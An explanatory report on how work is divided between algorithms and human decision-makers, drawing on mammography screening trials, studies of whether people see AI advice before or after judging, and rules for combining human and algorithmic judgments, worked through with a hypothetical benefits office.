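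Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's, and it passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but chance could easily produce a difference that large.

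The clearer gain was in sensitivity, the share of cancers in the study that screening caught, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Some of the improvement may have come from the marks on the images, which the control group's radiologists did not have. To isolate the effect of dividing the cases, a trial would need a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the marks.

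A hospital that updates its software should check its cut-off again, because a new version can change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions on past mammograms. The older one, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule most of the women who later developed those cancers would have had a single reader.

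The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

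Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left fewer cancers in the AI group than random assignment would have. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but they couldn't rule out every other reason a radiologist might have had for switching.

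The safety net alerts give more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although a second radiologist might have caught some of them. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many interval cancers followed. Much of the increase in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread, so some of the extra diagnoses may have led to unnecessary treatment.

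PRAIM also provides the numbers needed to apply the deferral rule. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them all and found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. Each examination was read twice, at an average of 39 seconds per reading, so radiologists spent roughly 170 hours for each cancer found. The same examinations led to 1,905 recalls, nearly all false alarms. If a health service stopped having radiologists read these examinations, it would save that time and avoid the false alarms, but it would miss the cancers.

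Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. The detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would be 15% lower, and radiologists would have 56.7% fewer examinations to read. But this is another calculation from cases that people did read, and it assumes that radiologists would stay as alert without the normal examinations.

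### Automate, assist or leave to people

A person who receives a case can also see the algorithm's prediction for it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether this helps. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an algorithm's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm lacked.

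Seeing patients' histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses. Seeing the algorithm's predictions did not improve them on average, although the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved diagnoses when the algorithm was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading. If a shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raises the algorithm's predicted probability of it, a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate confirmation counts the same shadow twice.

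Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the cases, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most patients should go either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Many more would go to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, so training might change the best division. The experiment is limited because the algorithm dates from 2019 and the "correct" diagnosis was the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, as most of these conditions have no definitive test.

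*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar result in theory. In its model, when people and the AI rely on largely the same information and people don't account for the overlap, having the AI assist a person is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

In another experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) asked people online to check facts. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed the uncertain cases to people along with its prediction. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases, and showing people the prediction made almost no difference. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident.

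The fact-checking experiment also comes closer than the screening studies to testing whether people's accuracy carries over to a new division of cases. The researchers used their measurements to predict accurately how well people would do under policies the experiment had not yet tested. But the plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), had each participant assess only eight statements in each setting, so the result may not hold for a caseworker who handles only hard claims for a year.

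### When the division itself is a decision

A rule for dividing cases can put some people at a disadvantage even if the algorithm never refuses anyone. Suppose the benefits office lets the algorithm approve claims but sends everything else to caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 10% of the eligible claims they see. One eligible claimant is approved by the algorithm and paid at once. Another faces a 10% risk of wrongful refusal by a caseworker because the algorithm did not approve the claim.

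This need not make anyone worse off, since without the algorithm both claimants would face the 10% risk. But caseworkers may take the algorithm's failure to approve a claim as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. To check, the office could mix in a random sample of claims that the algorithm would have paid, without telling caseworkers which ones they are. If caseworkers refuse similar claims more often when they know that the algorithm did not approve them, the division is influencing their decisions.

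Some American health insurers use a structure like this to decide whether to authorise treatment in advance. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer says AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna say they never use it to deny care. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners agrees that this is technically true, but objects that the software approves simple requests and sends the others for closer scrutiny, so "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway." Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who gain when insurers approve more care.

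Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for the requests that the software routes to reviewers and for the rest. Those figures would help, but the two groups contain different kinds of request, so a higher denial rate among the routed ones could simply mean that they were weaker. The random sample described above avoids that problem. Appeals against denials can't replace it, because each one concerns a single refusal and provides little evidence about the routing.

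In hiring, the division can leave some applicants with no human assessment at all. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined an AI interview tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews applicants by text chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Brännström and colleagues modelled three ways to fit it into the existing process:

| Arrangement | What the tool does | Who gets a human assessment |
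|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Takes applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Middle | Also replaces the separate scores that the recruiter and hiring manager used to give | Everyone on the ranked list, at a selection meeting |
| Full | Also replaces the selection meeting with a cut-off in the ranking | Only those above the cut-off |

In the full arrangement, people make the final choice, but they never see the applicants below the cut-off. In the middle arrangement, they could still choose a low-ranked applicant, but nobody comes to the meeting with an opinion of their own, and departing from the ranking takes extra work. These are models of what the municipality might do, and they don't show how recruiters would behave in practice.

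A welfare department can also use an algorithm to decide whom to check after it starts paying them. In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model that helps choose claims for staff to review in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says that staff will always decide each selected claim. It also says that the review programme has saved £1.7 billion, and that some selection criteria must stay secret to protect the benefit system.

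Critics are more concerned about who gets reviewed. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also reports that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Both critics and supporters of the model could cite that figure, because a more accurate model would spare many people a review that finds nothing wrong. To judge the model, the department also needs to review a random sample of the claims the model doesn't flag. That would show which errors the model misses and whether some groups face more reviews than their error rates justify.

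### Dividing the tasks within a case

An organisation can instead split the work on each case between an algorithm and people. In a hiring trial by Jabarian and Henkel, an AI led the job interviews and people then made the hiring decisions. Under this arrangement, no applicant misses out on a human decision because of a low rank. The AI can still influence the result through its questions, since recruiters can't consider answers to questions it didn't ask.

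In the benefits office, the algorithm could collect payslips and compare the rent on each form with the lease, leaving every decision to a caseworker. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, including 20 minutes of this paperwork. With the algorithm doing the paperwork, caseworkers would need 167 hours instead of 500 to review all 1,000 claims. Dividing the claims instead takes 150 hours, for 300 full reviews, and produces 71 errors. Dividing the tasks leaves the total at 120 errors unless the better paperwork also helps caseworkers judge the claims.

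The office could do both by having the algorithm decide the clear claims and prepare the files for the unclear ones. The caseworkers' reviews would then take only 50 hours. The office could spend some of the time saved telephoning employers and landlords about the unclear claims, where the caseworkers still make 57 errors.

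## Who judges first

An algorithm that prepares the file for an unclear claim can also recommend whether to grant or refuse the claim. If it does, the office has to choose when the caseworker sees the recommendation.

| Sequence | What the caseworker does | Likely error | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output first | Opens the claim with the algorithm's answer on the screen | Anchoring on that answer | Usually the least |
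| Judgment first | Records an answer, then sees the algorithm's and may revise | Clinging to the first answer | An extra step on every claim |
| Separate judgments | Records an answer and never sees the algorithm's | Conflicts that neither side can resolve | A colleague's time on every disagreement |

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one sees. A caseworker who opens a claim and sees "refuse" may read the rest of the file looking for reasons to refuse.

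Judging first avoids that, but to change the decision, a caseworker who has already written "grant" must reopen a file that seemed finished and admit a mistake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research linking reversed decisions to more regret, even when the reversal improved the result.

When the person and the algorithm judge separately, neither can influence the other. The tie-break structure that Berger and colleagues tested works this way. If the errors in the invented office are independent, the caseworkers and the algorithm disagree on 190 of the 1,000 claims. A colleague who spent 30 minutes on each disputed claim would need 95 hours.

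Showing caseworkers the algorithm's output first should make them accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. Suppose it raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points compared with having caseworkers judge first. If the algorithm makes fewer errors than the caseworkers, the number of errors then falls by 10% of the difference, and if it makes more, the number rises by 10% of the difference. Claims that both get wrong don't affect this difference because they count in both totals.

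| Claims | Caseworkers' errors alone | Algorithm's errors alone | Change in errors if the output comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 120 | 94 | 2.6 fewer |
| 700 clear | 63 | 14 | 4.9 fewer |
| 300 unclear | 57 | 80 | 2.3 more |

On this reasoning, caseworkers should see the algorithm's output before making their own judgment if the algorithm is better than they are, and afterward if they are better. The order has a small effect, because most of the benefit of accepting more good advice is offset by accepting more bad advice.

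### How far the output pulls people

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how seeing an AI's rating before judging a case affects people's verdicts. The 150 participants, who were from Spain and not recruited as legal professionals, each judged three criminal cases from witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, matching the statements in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a verdict with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave a verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

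In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the flawed rating gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had. Correct ratings improved accuracy by about as much as the flawed one reduced it. Among people who had seen them, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

However, the 66% was measured before people saw the flawed rating, and the advantage did not last. Once they saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. In the group that started with the rating, 34% were right at the same step, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

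Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright (25 of 150 in total). Most of those who missed the right answer chose "medium", including 32 of the 74 people who had judged first. A caseworker with a "request more documents" button can similarly avoid committing to an answer, which makes the claimant wait.

Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the statements indicated innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not. The flawed rating raised estimates of guilt even in these easy cases, though rarely enough to reverse a verdict.

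### Does predicting first improve the final answer?

The best-known evidence for judging first comes from Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), which reports two experiments with members of the public recruited online. In one, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. In the other, 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person assessed 40 real past cases.

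Green and Chen scored each prediction as one minus the squared error. Someone who put the risk at 30% scored 0.91 if nothing went wrong and 0.51 if it did. The average scores were:

| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its prediction at the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, before seeing it | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people, after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
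| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both experiments, people scored best when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, but their scores were only 1.0% higher for bail and 1.4% higher for loans than when they saw the algorithm's prediction at the start. Most of the gain over unaided people (0.022 of 0.032 for bail and 0.042 of 0.056 for loans) was already there before participants saw the algorithm's prediction for that case. Green and Chen attribute this to participants having learned to predict better by seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases. If so, predicting first may help newcomers most, and a session of 40 cases can't show how much it would help someone who has decided thousands.

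Having people predict first also reduced a racial disparity. People's final predictions tended to be higher than the algorithm's estimate for Black defendants and lower for white ones. This disparity was 2.3 percentage points when people saw the algorithm's estimate at the start and 0.6 points when they predicted first.

Predicting first did not teach people when to trust the algorithm. Because each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, the algorithm happened to do better for some than for others. Among people who predicted first, those who saw it do worse tended to rate it as more accurate.

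Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran a similar experiment on rearrest and detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders. Berger and colleagues report that participants judged 40 people from Pennsylvania sentencing records, learned the true outcome for each of the first 14, and saw the algorithm's predictions only after that. Even the group that saw predictions first had therefore practised forming its own view, which may help explain the results.

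The finding of no difference is also disputable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed the results against a benchmark for rational use of the advice. The benchmark was slightly higher when the prediction came first, so similar scores do not necessarily mean that people used the advice equally well.

### What happens with specialists

Specialists may be harder to sway than people recruited online. In the 2022 study, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded a full diagnosis before seeing the AI's results and could then revise it.

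Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. The revisions equaled about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag at the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Nearly all of this gap came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For flagged critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists looked at those more carefully whether or not they saw the flag first.

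The AI was right on 94% of findings. Radiologists who saw its results before judging were right on 91%, and those who judged before seeing them were right on 90%, a difference well within the range of chance. On the findings where radiologists are most likely to agree about the truth, seeing the AI's results first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. The loss was larger than the gain, but the AI was wrong on far fewer findings than it was right.

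Judging first took about as long as seeing the AI's results first, with averages of 189 and 191 seconds per image. However, the radiologists varied so much that a study of 19 people could not have detected a small difference. They also lacked the animals' medical histories and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

A later trial gave AI a larger role. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers had instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, using ordinary references, and then had to decide whether to revise their answers.

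| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references only | 75% | |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Doctors who used the AI in either order clearly outscored those who used ordinary references, but they did not outscore the AI alone. The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16), the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, but this was one of several comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory. The difference in time could also be due to chance, though it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded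 six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often changed their minds. Among those who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The AI gave these doctors reasons, while the radiologists had only flags and percentages. The doctors also had to decide explicitly whether to keep each answer.

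Everett and colleagues credit the structured exchange for the gains, because doctors using an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly in an earlier trial with the same cases. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, and doctors would probably find it harder to add anything to a stronger one.

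### The algorithm can anchor too

A language model's assessment may change when the model is given a person's judgment first, unlike the score from a points table. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors answered first, then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the model to disregard those answers in its own assessment. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

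The researchers made this comparison after the trial, but it reveals a serious weakness. A doctor who sees the same three diagnoses repeated back may mistake them for independent confirmation.

An office can prevent this by running the model on the claim alone and storing its answer before the caseworker starts. The caseworker can still judge first if the system hides the stored answer until they have decided. If the model later compares the two answers, it should do so in a separate step that leaves the stored answer unchanged.

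### Interfaces that make people think first

Requiring people to judge first is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes people think. Other designs show advice only on request, or use a deliberately slow algorithm so that people consider the case while they wait.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Agudo and colleagues, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a dish and choose a similar-tasting substitute with less. When the AI was wrong, people who had decided before seeing its advice did better than those who saw it first. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations, but none eliminated it.

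The experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists who judged first called the AI useful for 17% of images, against 36% for those who saw its results at the start, though with so few radiologists this difference could be chance. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues were enthusiastic about both orders, but they had volunteered for a study of AI.

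People's dislike of judging first matters more in an office than in an hour-long experiment. A caseworker who resents the extra step can enter "grant" on every claim just to see the algorithm's answer, which makes the first judgment worthless.

The forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* gave the largest benefits to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. An office that adopts such an interface could therefore see the least improvement among caseworkers who accept advice without much thought.

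### Why the findings conflict

In Green and Chen's experiments, people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Showing the AI's output first may have been slightly better for the radiologists and doctors, and Fogliato and colleagues found no difference when people predicted rearrest. In all of these experiments, the order had a small or uncertain effect on the accuracy of the final answer, even where it clearly changed how much people followed the advice.

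The quality of the advice explains part of the conflict. The radiologists and doctors worked with an AI that did at least as well as they did, so following it more often tended to help. Agudo and colleagues tested flawed advice, and following it did harm. Quality can't explain Green and Chen's result, because their algorithm was also better than the participants, yet predicting first still worked better. The most likely reason is the practice those participants got.

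Expertise has a less predictable effect. It could explain why the radiologists stuck to their first answers, but the doctors were also experts and often revised theirs. Whether people revise their answers may depend as much on whether the AI gives reasons as on their expertise.

Time pressure is harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on automated advice. A caseworker with a long queue might therefore anchor on the advice more strongly than people in these experiments did, and also rush a required first judgment.

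### Choosing an order and checking that it works

| Situation | Order to choose |
|---|---|
| The algorithm makes fewer errors than the caseworkers, but the law requires a person to decide | Output first |
| Caseworkers make fewer errors, or can find out facts that the algorithm lacks | Judgment first |
| The staff or the algorithm are new | Judgment first for a trial period, so that staff can compare answers |
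| An error costs enough to justify a colleague's time on every disagreement | Separate judgments |
| Caseworkers have only a few minutes per claim | Reduce the number of claims they review before adding a step |

If the two kinds of error have different costs, the office should compare harm scores instead of error counts.

Having the caseworker judge first also gives the office a record of what the caseworker thought before and after seeing the advice, and an audit can show which answer was right. When the output comes first, nobody knows what the caseworker would have decided without it.

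The office can also use the record to see when the order is failing. At the acceptance rates used earlier (34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice), caseworkers would change their answers on about 53 of the 190 claims where they and the algorithm at first disagree, correcting about 37 errors and introducing about 16. If they changed only 5% of the 190 answers, as the radiologists did, they would change about ten, and the office would be paying for an algorithm that hardly affects its decisions. If they changed all 190, total errors would fall to the algorithm's 94, but the 1,000 human reviews would no longer affect the result.

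A revision rate between those extremes can still hide a problem. The office should audit a sample of the disagreements, because caseworkers who adopt wrong advice as often as correct advice are not judging it. First judgments that take only a few seconds, or that are the same on almost every claim, are also a warning sign.

When the algorithm's output comes first, the office has no revisions to count, so it has to look at how often final decisions differ from the algorithm's. In Catalonia, officials use RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, the officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

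A low rate of disagreement could also mean that people and the algorithm independently reach the same answers. To find out, the office could hide the algorithm's answer on a random sample of claims. If caseworkers differ from the algorithm on 19% of those claims but on only 3% of the claims where they can see its answer, they are mostly adopting that answer instead of judging the claim.

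## Rules for combining two judgments

If a caseworker and the algorithm judge each claim separately, the office needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision. It could pay when either approves the claim, pay only when both do, or ask a second caseworker to settle disagreements. The choice of rule greatly changes the number of errors, even if nobody's judgment improves.

### One approval or two

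Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways for fallible people to screen projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, so the second evaluator can still approve a project that the first rejected. Each extra approval required is another chance to reject a project, whether good or bad, so requiring every evaluator to approve leads to fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful rejections than letting any one evaluator approve. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many evaluators to use and how many approvals to require, given the costs of the two errors and of each evaluation.

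*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first study to test the theory on a large sample, using 153,457 decisions to buy stocks by 609 American mutual funds. Funds have to report their holdings regularly, so a researcher can see the good stocks they passed over as well as the bad ones they bought. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds into 324 with a single manager, 233 whose managers decided jointly and 52 whose managers each bought stocks independently. He then compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from stocks the fund had recently held.

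Funds whose managers decided independently bought 30% to 50% more stocks than funds whose managers decided jointly. They missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones, as the theory predicts. Single-manager funds fell in between, although the difference between them and jointly managed funds could be due to chance.

The two kinds of error added up to about the same total in all three groups. Stock returns are so hard to predict that the structure could only trade one kind of error for the other. Benefits claims are easier to judge, so the rule can also change the total.

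The effects were also small, with structure explaining less than 1% of the variation in either error. The funds had chosen their own structures. Where a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they decided jointly.

### The office under each rule

Suppose first that the errors in the benefits office are independent. The caseworker and the algorithm then both refuse about 6 eligible claims (800 × 0.10 × 0.08). If one approval is enough, those are the only wrongful refusals. But each of the 200 ineligible claims has two chances of approval, so the office wrongly grants 200 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.85) = 64 of them.

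If both must approve, the office makes 200 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 6 wrongful grants but wrongly refuses 800 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.92) ≈ 138 eligible claimants.

Under the tie-break rule, a second caseworker decides the claims on which the first caseworker and the algorithm disagree, about 131 eligible claims and 58 ineligible ones. With the same error rates as the first, the second caseworker wrongly refuses 13 of the 131 and wrongly grants 12 of the 58. Adding the claims that the first caseworker and the algorithm both got wrong gives about 20 wrongful refusals and 18 wrongful grants.

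| Rule | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors | Caseworker reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 80 | 40 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Algorithm alone | 64 | 30 | 94 | 0 |
| Pay if either approves | 6 | 64 | 70 | 234 |
| Pay only if both approve | 138 | 6 | 144 | 766 |
| Second caseworker breaks ties | 20 | 18 | 37 | 1,189 |
| Majority of three caseworkers | 22 | 21 | 43 | 2,208 |

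One total is off by one because of rounding. The review counts for the two rules without a tie-break assume that the algorithm decides first. Caseworkers can then skip the 766 claims it approves if one approval is enough, or the 234 it refuses if both must approve.

The tie-break makes the fewest errors, but it does not always do the least harm. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant, paying when either approves does less harm and needs only a fifth as many reviews. Requiring both approvals does less harm than the tie-break only if a wrongful grant is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Few people would weigh the errors that way for benefits, though they might for licences to handle explosives.

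The rules also differ in what the algorithm can do alone. If both must approve, the algorithm can refuse a claimant whom the caseworker would have paid, and this happens to about 58 eligible people. If one approval is enough, the algorithm can pay a claim by itself but can't refuse one. With tie-breaks, at least one person has agreed with every decision. So an office that may not refuse anyone without a person's agreement can't require both approvals, but it can use either of the other two rules.

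An office that uses tie-breaks can still shift the balance between the two errors by moving the algorithm's cut-off, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The title is their name for the tie-break structure. If the cut-off is so low that the algorithm approves everything, the office pays when either caseworker approves, because a refusal by the first only sends the claim to the second. If the algorithm refuses everything, both caseworkers must approve. Cut-offs between the two give a range of compromises, and changing a cut-off is much easier than retraining staff to be slightly more lenient.

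### When both make the same mistakes

The table above depends heavily on the assumption that the algorithm and the caseworker make errors independently. Suppose instead that their errors overlap as much as possible, so that the caseworker also misjudges every claim that the algorithm misjudges.

| Rule | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if either approves | 64 | 40 | 104 |
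| Pay only if both approve | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Tie-break, second caseworker errs at the usual rates on disputed claims | 66 | 32 | 98 |
| Tie-break, second caseworker repeats the first one's mistakes | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Most of the gain from combining judgments disappears if the algorithm is right whenever it and the caseworker disagree. Paying when either approves then leaves 64 eligible people without money instead of 6, which is no better than the algorithm alone. Requiring both approvals lets through 30 ineligible claims instead of 6. Having a second caseworker break ties can't reduce errors below the algorithm's 94, because that caseworker can only agree with the algorithm or add errors.

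Real errors fall between these extremes. In the office, the caseworkers and the algorithm make most of their shared mistakes on the 300 unclear claims. Even if their errors are independent within the clear claims and within the unclear ones, both are wrong on about 16 claims, compared with about 12 if every claim were equally hard.

Two people often share more mistakes with each other than with an algorithm. *The hybrid confirmation tree* reanalysed six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In five of them, people's judgments correlated more closely with one another than with the AI's. In the sixth, on rearrest, the two correlations were nearly equal.

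Berger and colleagues calculated that the tie-break, which replaces one of three human judges with an AI, was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 people. Part of this advantage came from the AI being more accurate than the average person in these datasets. If errors are independent and the AI is less accurate than the people, replacing a person with it makes the majority less accurate.

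### The tie-break against advice

In most offices that use an algorithm, one person sees its advice and decides, rather than a panel of three. *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, is more relevant to these offices because it compares the tie-break with that advisory structure. It draws on 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, specialists diagnosing growths in colonoscopy videos, and online workers trying to spot fake hotel reviews.

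For each case, the researchers averaged the tie-break's results over every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice.

The pooled gain was 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), and gains in the individual datasets ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points. In four of the ten datasets, the interval includes zero. The expert colonoscopists needed a second person least often, in 20% of cases according to a table in the paper, although the main text gives the minimum as 22%.

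Berger and colleagues explain the difference with two formulas. Let *P* be the probability that a person working alone is right and *A* the probability that the AI is right. As before, *c* and *s* are the shares of correct and wrong advice that people accept when they disagree with the AI. If errors are independent, the accuracy of each structure is:

Tie-break: *PA* + *P*(1 − *A*)*P* + (1 − *P*)*AP*

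Advisory: *PA* + *P*(1 − *A*)(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*Ac*

The first term in each formula covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right at first, and the third those where only the AI is. The formulas differ only in the last factor of the second and third terms, which is the chance of ending up with the right answer after a disagreement. With a tie-break, this chance is *P*, the second person's ordinary accuracy. With advice, it depends on how well the first person can tell good advice from bad.

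Subtracting *P* from the tie-break formula gives the gain in accuracy over one person working alone, *P*(1 − *P*)(2*A* − 1), which is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If errors are independent, adding even a mediocre algorithm and a second person to break ties therefore improves accuracy, though perhaps not by enough to justify paying the second person.

### Why tie-breakers used the AI's answer more

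Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, while advised people accepted correct advice 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers chose the correct answer only 47% of the time, while advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time.

The tie-break was more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was right, the tie-break was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advice, and when the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. If those gaps stayed the same, the tie-break would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. A change in the law could reduce a benefits algorithm's accuracy that much overnight, and an office that relied on tie-breaks would then make more errors than one that relied on advice.

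Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues use to analyse advice-taking, offers a way to check whether tie-breakers are actually better at telling when the AI is right. It measures people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice separately from their general willingness to accept advice. The measure of ability is *z*(*c*) − *z*(*s*), where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, and zero means that people can't tell the difference.

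At the pooled acceptance rates of 34% and 20%, advised people score about 0.43. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a score of about 0.48. These scores are rough because they use averages over very different datasets, but they suggest that tie-breakers are hardly better than advised people at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference is that tie-breakers side with the AI much more often, and when a person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right in 21 cases for every 13 in which the person was.

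People who get AI advice might match the tie-break by accepting more of it, without a second person. The fake hotel reviews provide some evidence for this. People alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The tie-break beat plain advice by 6.6 points, its largest gain in any dataset. But when people were also told how accurate the AI was, advice beat the tie-break by 6.0 points. Telling people the AI's accuracy costs almost nothing, so an office should try that before paying for tie-breakers.

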